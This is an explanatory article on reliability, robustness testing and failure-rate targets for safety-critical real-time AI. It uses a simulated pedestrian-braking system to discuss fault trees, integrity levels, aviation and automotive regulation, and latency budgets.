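# Reliability requirements and robustness testing for safety-critical AI in real-time operation

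## What reliability means for an AI system that must act in time

Some AI systems can injure or kill someone if they give a wrong or late answer. Examples include software that detects pedestrians for an automated car, a learned component in an aircraft, and a patient monitor in a hospital. Engineers call a system real-time when its answer counts as correct only if it arrives before a deadline. The reliability of such a system is the probability that it works as required for a stated time under stated conditions of use.

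Engineers developed reliability methods for mechanical parts, electronics and hand-written programs. These methods are harder to apply to systems that learn their behaviour from data, and the figures that machine-learning researchers usually publish, especially accuracy, do not measure reliability.

### One cycle of a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency-braking system small enough for a reader to follow in full. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. It has a radar, a forward-facing camera that supplies ten images a second, and a neural network (a program that learns from labelled examples) trained to find pedestrians.

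A cycle starts with the radar. When it detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep moving as they are. If that time is under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the network, which decides whether it shows a pedestrian. If it does, a second network compares the image with the training data and flags it if it is too different. Hand-written rules then check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the combined confidence exceeds a threshold, the last module calculates a brake level and signals the brakes.

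Every step can go wrong. The radar can miss a person, in which case the image never reaches the network. If a pedestrian starts running, the estimated time to collision will be wrong. Low sun can wash out the image. The network can miss a person or mistake a traffic cone for one, and the second network, meant to prevent needless braking, can reject a real pedestrian in unusual clothes. The system also loses time, because the latest image may already be a tenth of a second old and each check adds further delay. At 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK allows for, the car covers about 1.9 metres between one image and the next and about 78 metres in four seconds.

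### Faults, failures and safety

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

Suppose SMIRK's training images contain nobody in a long dark coat. That gap is a fault, and it stays dormant until such a person steps into the road. If the network then misses the person in one image, that is an error. If it detects the person in the next image and the car brakes in time, the error does not become a failure. SMIRK's requirements allow for such isolated misses: in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one of the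 five.

Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification is inadequate. SMIRK could fail this way because its developers limited the requirement on body position to upright pedestrians. A car that ran over someone lying in the road would not violate that requirement.

A dangerous failure is one that can lead to injury or death; other failures only reduce performance. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, illustrate the difference with traffic lights: reading red as green is safety-critical, while reading green as red mostly causes delay. The distinction is harder to make for a pedestrian detector, because both kinds of mistake can kill. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one that the driver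 can still control by braking. They rate braking for a "ghost", such as a cone that the network takes for a person, as slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to control, so braking whenever the system is in doubt is not a safe rule.

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A system can have either safety or reliability without the other. A car that won't start is unreliable but quite safe while it sits in a garage. A braking system that works faultlessly for ten thousand hours and then fails to stop the car before it hits a child was very reliable by most standards, but it was not safe.

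### Accurate but unreliable, robust but wrong

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for AI risk, defines reliability as the ability to perform without failure over a given time interval and under given conditions. A classifier's accuracy, the share of test inputs it answers correctly, involves no time interval and covers only the conditions in the test set.

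The difference between average accuracy and reliability matters most when errors come in clusters. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a pedestrian detector in a simulator. In one run, the car turned into low sun, glare saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the network missed a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. If those were the only errors in an hour of driving at ten images a second (36,000 images), accuracy over the hour would be 99.97%. Yet at 70 km/h, the car would travel 23 metres towards the pedestrian during the 12 missed frames.

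Robustness is the degree to which a system's output stays correct when its input or surroundings change in specified ways. Much research tests only whether the output stays the same. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image, which is perfectly robust by this weaker test but useless. When they assess reliability, they count only robustness towards the true label.

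*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this distinction into two requirements. Both concern changes to an image, such as added frost or blur, that are too mild to affect human viewers. Prediction-preservation requires the network's labels to stay the same after such a change. Correctness-preservation requires the network to perform at least as well on the changed images as on the originals. The "dog" classifier meets both requirements, because its labels don't change and its accuracy is equally poor on both sets of images, provided they contain the same share of dogs. So even correctness-preservation, the stricter requirement, needs a separate minimum for accuracy on the original images.

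### Deadlines and conditions of use

A deadline is hard if a late answer is a failure even when it is correct. It is soft if lateness only makes the answer less valuable, as when a navigation screen takes an extra second to redraw a route. Yang and Wang give a typical hard deadline: the brakes must engage within 100 milliseconds after a hazard is detected.

A pedestrian detector has both soft and hard deadlines. If one image takes 150 milliseconds when it should take 100, the car loses some margin, but the next image may make up for it. The deadline for avoiding a collision is hard, because after a certain moment even full braking can't stop the car before it reaches the person. Braking after that moment still lowers the speed of impact, and SMIRK's requirements call for it.

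The "stated conditions" in the definition of reliability need two descriptions, the operational design domain and the operational profile. The operational design domain lists the conditions in which a system should work. SMIRK's is deliberately small: a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and situations the system encounters in actual use.

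Two roads can fit the same domain and have very different profiles. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians on a regular grid, in which speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second are equally common, but real pedestrians mostly walk. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 100 walkers and 1 in 10 runners. It misses 5.5% of people on a test set with equal numbers of each, but only about 1.5% on a road where one pedestrian in twenty runs. The profile may not match the training or test data to begin with, and it can also shift after release, as *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) warns.

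### Per input, per demand, per hour

For a classifier, the most basic measure is the probability of misclassification per input. Dong and colleagues write it as

$$\lambda = \int_{X} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Here $X$ is the set of all possible inputs, $I(x)$ equals 1 if the classifier gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the operational profile, which gives the probability (strictly, the probability density) that $x$ is the next input. The integral adds up the mistakes, each weighted by how often it will occur, so a mistake on an image that no camera ever records adds nothing.

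Dong and colleagues present this as an extension of an older measure, the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when it must act. For SMIRK, a demand is a pedestrian on a collision course, which yields about forty images over four seconds. Converting the per-input measure into a probability of failure on demand is hard because the per-input measure treats successive inputs as independent, an assumption that fits video poorly. Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 1 image out of 100, and five misses in a row use up the safety margin. If misses are independent, the network misses all five images in a given run with probability $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. If misses come in long stretches, as they did in the glare, the probability is close to one in a hundred, about a hundred million times higher for the same error rate per image.

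The third measure is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour or per mile. For missed pedestrians, it is the number of demands per hour times the probability of failure on demand. With one demand in 1,000 hours and one failure in 100 demands, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours. Ghost braking occurs without a demand, so a rate per hour measures it better than a probability of failure on demand. SMIRK's requirements allow false detections in 0.1% of images. That would be 36 an hour if the network examined every image, but it runs only when the radar reports an object less than four seconds away, so the actual number depends on how often that happens.

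### Why older methods fit learned components badly

Conventional methods require a specification of correct behaviour. An engineer can write one for a relay in a line or two, but nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian. Hu and colleagues observe that engineers turn to machine learning because they cannot write clear requirements. SMIRK's developers could specify speeds, distances and error rates, but they had to rely on labelled examples to show what a pedestrian looks like.

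The number of possible inputs is the next difficulty. SMIRK's camera image has 752 by 480 pixels, so even in greyscale with 256 levels, the number of different images has about 869,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise, but there is no list of the ones that matter. According to Dong and colleagues, this makes both of the usual statistical approaches harder to use. Methods that rely on test results alone need very large samples, while Bayesian methods combine test results with prior knowledge, which is hard to obtain for a learned component.

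An AI system can also be confidently wrong without raising an alarm, which Yang and Wang call a silent failure. They tested their simulated detector in 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. It had to detect a pedestrian within 30 metres, with confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of frames. It was 99% reliable in the ordinary scenarios but failed in 31 of the difficult ones, and gave no internal sign of trouble in any of the 31. In two of them, it labelled the person with high confidence as another object, such as a statue.

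Silent failures are older than AI. Avižienis and colleagues already called them "unsignaled failures", and Yang and Wang grant that conventional software can have them too. But when a conventional program fails, it often crashes or returns an error code, which other components can act on, whereas a network that misses a pedestrian returns an output of the usual form.

### What a claim of reliability has to contain

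*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) is the most recent attempt to define reliability for AI. Pan, Hong and Xie consider an AI system reliable if people can depend on it to do its job for a given length of time in given conditions of use, and if clear evidence supports this. The standard definition does not require evidence. They argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence expires when any of these conditions, or the system itself, materially changes. For example, a pedestrian detector would need new evidence of reliability after being retrained.

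They also require a measure of exposure, meaning the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Companies that test automated cars in California report every disengagement, or exit from autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019 Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times higher, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with Waymo's 0.083. These rates do not measure dangerous failures, since a disengagement is not a crash and a car can behave hazardously without disengaging.

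Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels:

| Level | What fails | In a braking system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | A prediction is wrong, or a part responds too slowly | The network misses a pedestrian |
| 2. Operational loop | Outputs look plausible, but the system skips a check or escalates too late | The software omits the physical sanity check |
| 3. Conduct | The system acts outside what its operators authorised | It brakes outside its permitted conditions |
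| 4. Network and governance | Connected systems fail together, or oversight is weak | Two cameras feed copies of one network, and both miss the same person |

The braking examples are illustrations. The paper is mostly about AI agents that use software tools, and its third level in particular fits a brake controller loosely. The fourth level is more relevant than it first appears, because experiments that Pan and colleagues cite found that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. This invalidates the common shortcut of multiplying the failure probabilities of duplicate parts. Pan and colleagues place latency at the first level, which is debatable for real-time systems. Five components can each finish within their own time limit and still produce a late brake signal when their delays add up, which looks more like a failure of the loop.

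### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate failure

Testing can have two aims. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) describes debug testing as the search for as many faults as possible, regardless of how often they would matter in use. The other kind, which that paper calls operational testing and Dong and colleagues call assessment testing, estimates the chance that the system will err in operation.

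Yang and Wang's difficult scenarios are debug testing, designed to provoke known weaknesses. The 31 failures in 100 runs are very useful to engineers who want to know what to fix, but estimating the failure rate on the road also requires the operational profile, which specifies how often such conditions occur. If difficult conditions made up 1% of drives, and the ordinary scenarios represented the rest with a failure rate of 1%, the detector would fail in about 1.3% of drives. If difficult conditions made up 10%, it would fail in 4%.

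Assessment testing has the opposite weakness. It draws its tests from the operational profile, which gives an unbiased estimate, but a good system passes nearly all of them and the testers learn little about what is wrong with it. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) describes a choice between an unrepresentative test suite that exposes failures and a representative one that exposes few. Its method, DeepEST, selects tests from operational data to find many failures and still estimate accuracy in use. SMIRK's regular grid of scenarios covers its small domain systematically, but it has no weights for how often each scenario occurs, so it cannot yield a failure rate for any actual road.

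## How the permitted failure rate is set

No braking system works every time, so someone must decide how often it may fail dangerously. Engineers start from the harm that people will tolerate, work out which events could cause it, and set a maximum rate of dangerous failures for the whole system. They then divide that rate among the parts, one of which may be a neural network, and convert the network's share into a rate testers can measure, such as missed detections per pedestrian encountered.

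### From tolerable harm to a system target

Setting the permitted failure rate begins with a hazard analysis. For each function of the system, engineers ask what would happen if it were missing, late, wrong or active when not wanted, and rate the severity of the result. For the pedestrian detector, this identifies the two hazards already described: missing a person and braking for something that isn't there. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, states in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that the worse the effect of a failure, the less probable it must be.

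The best-known target, from civil aviation, is that a failure that could destroy a large aircraft may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on aircraft systems, explains the origin of this figure. Historically, serious accidents occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them.

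The billion-hour figure applies to a single failure condition, and the target for the whole aircraft is looser. The figure also rests on a round guess that an aircraft has about 100 such conditions. An aircraft with 1,000 could meet the limit for each and still crash from system failures ten times as often as intended.

| Failure condition | Permitted frequency per flight hour | Usual development assurance level |
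|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | below $10^{-9}$ | A |
| Hazardous | below $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Major | below $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Minor | below $10^{-3}$ | D |

The letters indicate how rigorously a company must develop and check the equipment. The guidance also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, regardless of any calculation.

Carmakers use a different scheme. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (up to 4), and for how hard it is for people to avoid that harm (up to 3). A total of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A.

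Because of the score for control, the same mistake by the same network can get a higher level in a car without a driver than in a car with one. Suppose a missed pedestrian can be fatal and the situation is common. If nearly every driver would notice and brake, the total is 8 and the hazard gets level B. If the car has no driver, the total is 10 and the hazard gets level D.

### Dividing the target with a fault tree

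A fault tree starts with the dangerous event and works down through the combinations of causes that could produce it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

Suppose the makers of a braking system like SMIRK tolerate one failure to brake for a pedestrian in two million hours, or $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. Five things could cause it: the radar misses the person, the network misses the person, the later checks reject a correct detection, the brake signal arrives too late, or the brakes fail. Any one of these is enough to cause the failure, so dividing the total equally allows each a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour. The shares can then be adjusted. If the brakes fail at only a tenth of their permitted rate, the unused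 part can be added to the network's share.

SMIRK has two sensors, but neither can make up for a miss by the other, because the camera image reaches the network only after the radar has detected something. An AND gate would require a second route to the brakes, such as another sensor with its own detector. Suppose the camera route then misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the other route misses 1 in 100. If the misses are independent, both routes miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters. If the second route fails in a tenth of the cases in which the camera route does, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, they miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters.

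That factor of ten is easy to overlook because each route still performs as claimed on its own. EASA therefore tells applicants to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, however, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently at the failure rates aviation needs, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

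### What the integrity levels cover

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, expresses targets as four safety integrity levels, or SILs. It has one scale for functions that act rarely and another for those that act often or continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, reproduce the upper limits:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
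|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below $10^{-1}$ | below $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | below $10^{-2}$ | below $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | below $10^{-3}$ | below $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | below $10^{-4}$ | below $10^{-8}$ |

Each level covers a factor of ten, so SIL 4 goes down to $10^{-5}$ per demand or $10^{-9}$ per hour. In every row the two limits differ by a factor of 10,000, so they describe the same frequency of accidents if a demand arises about once in 10,000 hours. That is close to one demand a year (8,760 hours), which is the standard's dividing line between the two scales.

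"SIL 3 software" has usually not been shown to fail less than once in ten million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood describe an apparent oddity of IEC 61508, which is that a safety function gets a level, and with it a reliability requirement, but nobody has to demonstrate that its software meets the requirement. Developers have to follow recommended methods instead. The automotive standard is similar. At level D, its target for random hardware failures is below $10^{-8}$ per hour, but it has no such figure for software.

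Engineers can calculate a failure rate for hardware because it wears out. They can run a thousand relays and count how many fail. Software doesn't wear out, and any fault in it is there from the first day until someone removes it. In usual aviation practice, as EASA describes it, only hardware counts as failing at random, nobody quantifies the reliability of software as such, and a recognised development process is supposed to make dangerous errors unlikely enough.

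Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either correct or incorrect, but add that its inputs arrive more or less at random, so its failures do too. On that view, it makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that software necessarily inherits a share of its safety function's reliability requirement, and that showing it meets that share should be routine. They know of very few cases in which anyone has done so adequately.

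Neural networks make the old arrangement harder to defend, because the prescribed methods assume code that people wrote from requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, give an example in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Testers of conventional software measure coverage, which is how much of the code their tests have exercised. In a neural network, every neuron helps process every input, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight, a number the network learned in training, back to a requirement.

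### From hours to images

Targets come in failures per hour or per trip, while tests of a classifier count errors per image. Butler and Finelli derive a conversion for any program that handles a steady stream of inputs. Let $p$ be the probability of failure on one input, the same for every input and independent of what happened before. The program then gets through $n$ inputs without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. If it receives $K$ inputs per hour for $t$ hours, $n = Kt$, and the probability of at least one failure is

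$$P = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Ktp}$$

The approximation is very close when $p$ is small and $Kt$ is large. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{Kt}$$

For small $P$ the numerator is almost exactly $P$, so in practice one divides the permitted probability by the number of inputs.

Butler and Finelli's example is a system that may fail with probability $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour mission and processes ten inputs a second. That makes 36,000 inputs an hour and 360,000 in the mission, so

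$$p = \frac{10^{-9}}{360{,}000} \approx 2.78 \times 10^{-15}$$

This permits one failure in about 360 trillion inputs. Image classifiers fail far more often, but this alone does not show that they are useless for safety, because the formula counts any wrong output as a system failure. That may suit a flight controller, where every command moves a control surface, but most of a pedestrian detector's wrong outputs about single images have no consequences.

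### From hours to pedestrians

For the detector it makes more sense to count demands. The fault tree above allowed the network $10^{-7}$ dangerous misses per hour. Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path once in 100 hours of driving. Then

$$\frac{10^{-7}\ \text{misses per hour}}{10^{-2}\ \text{demands per hour}} = 10^{-5}\ \text{misses per demand}$$

Suppose the network is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 100,000 where people step into the vehicle's path once in 100 hours. In a city where they do so once in ten hours, it can miss only one in a million for the same number of accidents per hour. A per-demand target is therefore incomplete without the frequency of demands, which depends on the operational profile, not the network.

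The two scales of IEC 61508 also rate this target very differently. As a rate per hour, $10^{-7}$ lies on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. As a probability per demand, $10^{-5}$ is the strictest edge of SIL 4. The hourly scale is the right one here, because a car driven 400 hours a year would meet four such pedestrians, and the per-demand scale covers at most one demand a year. A buyer learns little from a quoted SIL if the supplier doesn't say which scale it comes from.

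The permitted error rate for a single image depends on how errors in successive images are related. Assume that the car hits the pedestrian only if the network misses the pedestrian in all five images from the last half-second in which braking would help. Let $p$ now be the chance of a miss in any one image, and $c$ the chance that a miss is followed by another in the next image. The network misses the pedestrian in all five with probability $p\,c^4$, which must not exceed $10^{-5}$.

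| Assumption | Permitted misses per image |
|---|---|
| Five misses in a row cause the accident, and misses are independent ($c = p$) | 1 in 10 |
| Five in a row, and half of all misses lead to another ($c = 0.5$) | 1 in 6,250 |
| Five in a row, and every miss leads to another ($c = 1$) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Any wrong image counts as a failure (Butler and Finelli's formula, applied to $10^{-7}$ per hour) | 1 in 360 billion |

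All four rows express the same target of $10^{-7}$ per hour. The independent case allows far too high an error rate, since errors like those in Yang and Wang's simulated glare come close to the case $c = 1$. A team that assumed independence and specified "90% of images" could meet its specification and still have several thousand times the permitted number of accidents.

Setting the target per pedestrian encounter avoids the problem of clustered errors, because each encounter counts as one success or one failure however the errors within it are grouped. Someone has to define an encounter, including when it starts and how late a detection can come and still count. Encounters can also be correlated, for example when ten people cross in the same low sun. Ghost braking still needs a separate hourly limit.

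### Aviation's rules for learned components

EASA's general principle is that an AI system may pose no more risk than an equivalent traditional one. EASA (2026) repeated in a September conference paper that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". So in principle, the table at the start of this section applies to both neural networks and valves.

Under its 2024 concept paper, the agency will at first accept only applications in which the machine-learning part contains no items at assurance level A or B, the top levels in that table. It also doesn't let applicants assign a lower level to an item inside that part, which they could otherwise do to get around the limit. The agency's reasons are that there is little operational experience with its guidance and that nobody yet has an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at those levels.

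For applications below that ceiling, EASA asks for an estimate of how often the component will fail, which it has not usually asked of software. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, the developer's performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each way the component can fail. In one method the agency outlines, the applicant defines the failure modes, picks metrics that reflect them, and measures the error on the data used in development. The applicant then adds a margin for the generalisation gap, which is how much worse the model may do on new data. If a detector misses 0.8% of pedestrians in the development data and the gap is at most 0.5 percentage points, the safety assessment has to use 1.3%. Next, the applicant works out how later processing, such as a plausibility check, changes that figure, and looks for regions of the operational design domain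 where errors are concentrated.

EASA warns that such errors are averages, and acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is hard and needs more research. The warning about averages matters most for the detector. An average of 1.3% over all conditions could mean 1.3% in every condition, or almost no errors in daylight and a great many at dusk.

US regulators have started with single applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the test case, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots and uses a small neural network in place of a more demanding computation. Collins and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose it because a failure would have little effect, since the function is at level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. They agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the network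 had to meet all the usual assurance requirements.

The two authorities and the industry are trying to agree on a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first version will cover only levels C and D because, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, there is no agreement yet on guidance for A and B. An August 2025 presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing the standard, gave June 2026 as the target, but the page for EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

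In the EU, EASA also published a proposal in November 2025, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said the rules would initially limit how critical AI systems may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. A second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation law. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and frameworks to amend. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a new draft of its concept paper, which for the first time covers systems that operate with the human at a distance or absent.

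### Rules for automated cars

Car regulators have taken a different approach to numbers. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The rules come in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 binds countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada, each of which must decide whether to put it into national law. Before the vote, the US law firm Sidley predicted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States almost certainly won't adopt it.

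An automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Neither text turns this into a permitted number of collisions per hour or per mile. One of the draft requirements Sidley quotes is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this requires a failure rate of zero, which nobody could demonstrate, so the assessment depends on the manufacturer's argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

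That argument is the safety case, a structured set of claims with the evidence for each and the reasoning that connects them. For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians within its operational design domain. Narrower claims would support it: the network misses at most 1 in 100,000 pedestrians in the car's path, the car detects when glare blinds the camera, and it slows down when that happens. Each of these would need test results, simulations or an analysis of the design, along with a reason to think that the evidence applies to real streets. An assessor can challenge any claim, evidence or reasoning in the case, for example if the tests contained no glare or the engineers estimated the number of pedestrians from the wrong city.

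Besides a safety case, the UN texts require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, report critical events, submit safety data every year, and keep the software from changing its own driving behaviour on the road. In March 2026 the co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The rules cover only systems that do all of the driving within their domain, so they would not cover SMIRK, which only brakes on behalf of a human driver.

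Three industry standards help manufacturers develop the safety argument, but none sets a general failure rate that an AI component must achieve. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see into the sun. It leaves developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends that approach and ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles, including training data and the safety requirements for a model. UL 4600, a US standard first issued in April 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should address and includes long lists of hazards that developers might overlook.

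### Medical devices and the EU's AI Act

Makers of medical devices also set their own limits. Under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises, a manufacturer estimates the severity and probability of each harm and decides in advance what is acceptable. The probability is difficult to estimate for software, so under IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, developers assume that the software will fail and consider only how severe the harm could be when deciding how rigorous their work must be. Software in a patient monitor that could miss a cardiac arrest must therefore meet the strictest requirements, even if its makers expect it to fail rarely.

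For AI devices, the FDA also recommended in draft guidance from January 2025 that companies report performance with confidence intervals and separately for different groups of patients. Under guidance finalized in December 2024, a company can get advance approval for specified changes to a model if it also says how it will test them.

The EU's AI Act also has few numerical requirements. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety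 laws. The Act affects aircraft and cars mainly through changes to their sectors' legislation, which is why EASA is writing its own rules in response.

### A number or an argument

Ladkin and Littlewood's point about inherited requirements is a good reason to set a numerical failure rate. If the whole braking system has a target, the network has one too, even if nobody writes it down, and leaving it unwritten makes it harder to notice when the parts' combined failure rate exceeds the system's target. A numerical claim can also be shown to be wrong. A record of 200 misses in a million encounters would cast obvious doubt on a claim of 1 miss in 100,000, while "no unreasonable risk" may be compatible with almost any record. The careful human driver standard is also hard to test, because the UN texts don't specify how many pedestrians such a driver would hit, so two manufacturers can use the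 same words for quite different rates. US vehicle standards are more exacting in this respect, because federal law requires them to be specific and objective.

The opposing worry is that the number will have little connection to how often the system actually fails. Butler and Finelli argue that no practicable amount of testing could confirm the strictest targets (see the section on failure-free operation). As the table of permitted misses showed, the permitted error rate per image can also change by a factor of 10,000 depending on an assumption about correlation that hardly anyone outside the team will read. A fault tree also counts any cause the analysts didn't think of as contributing zero, and for a component used on open streets, those missing causes may be the largest contribution to the failure rate.

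A good safety case probably needs both kinds of claim. The older practice of setting a numerical failure rate for hardware and a development method for software depended on confidence in the method. That confidence is lower for learned components, and the FAA has complained that the draft of ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. This strengthens the case for measuring how often the network fails, although failure rates are hardest to measure for learned components. To check the claim for the pedestrian detector, an outsider would need at least a limit on failures per encounter, a definition of an encounter, the assumed number of encounters per hour, and a commitment to replace that assumption with counts from the road.

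## How a late answer becomes a failure

Even if a detector correctly recognises a pedestrian, the car can still hit them if the result comes too late for braking to help. To prevent this, engineers divide the available time among the steps from sensor to brakes, then check that each step stays within its share. Dividing the time is simple arithmetic, but checking is much harder when one of the steps is a neural network.

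### A time budget for the pedestrian detector

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so it travels another 1.39 metres for every 100 milliseconds of delay. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 20 metres ahead. On a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared stops the car in 12.1 metres. That leaves 7.9 metres, or about 570 milliseconds, for everything that happens before the brakes take full effect. The figures below are round assumptions, not measurements of SMIRK.

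| Step | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Capture: waiting for the next image | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| Capture: exposing and reading out the image | 30 ms | 0.4 m |
| Queueing and transfer to the processor | 20 ms | 0.3 m |
| Inference: the network examines the image | 110 ms | 1.5 m |
| Tracking: waiting for a second image to confirm the first | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| Decision, including plausibility checks | 10 ms | 0.1 m |
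| Braking: pressure builds up | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Total before full braking | 570 ms | 7.9 m |

The other steps leave about 110 milliseconds for inference. The camera sets a slightly stricter limit, because it delivers a new image every 100 milliseconds. A network that needs 110 milliseconds per image falls 10 milliseconds further behind with each one, so after ten images its answers are an additional 100 milliseconds late, unless the software discards old images.

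The time budget applies only to this speed and road. At 55 km/h the car needs 14.6 metres to brake, which leaves 350 milliseconds before braking must start, less than the steps other than inference take. At 50 km/h, the car hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h if the answer arrives 100 milliseconds late and at about 24 km/h if it arrives 200 milliseconds late.

Published latency figures often cover only part of this chain. *Holistic Heterogeneous Scheduling for Autonomous* (2025) defines end-to-end latency as the time from sensor data to decision, so it excludes the brakes, the largest item in the table. It also cites a loss of 3.5 metres of obstacle-avoidance range per 100 milliseconds of delay, which is how far a car travels in that time at 126 km/h. The decision step can take much longer than 10 milliseconds. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was programmed to wait one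 second before emergency braking.

### Execution time, response time and jitter

The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a piece of software is the longest it can take on a given processor when nothing interrupts it. Response time includes waiting, and runs from the moment the work is ready, for instance when an image arrives, until it finishes. Jitter is the variation in response time. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, define it as the longest response time minus the shortest:

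$$J = \max_k R_k - \min_k R_k$$

A constant delay is easier to correct for than a varying one. If an answer is always 80 milliseconds old, the tracker can calculate where the pedestrian is now. If its age varies between 20 and 140 milliseconds, the tracker has to know the age of each answer to do the same.

Response-time analysis calculates the longest response time from the execution times. On a processor where urgent tasks interrupt less urgent ones, the standard equation is

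$$R = C + \sum_j \left\lceil \frac{R}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j$$

$C$ is the task's own WCET. $C_j$ is the WCET of each more urgent task, and $T_j$ is the interval at which it recurs. The brackets round up to a whole number. $R$ is on both sides because a longer response leaves time for more interruptions. Engineers therefore start with a guess and repeat the calculation until $R$ stops changing.

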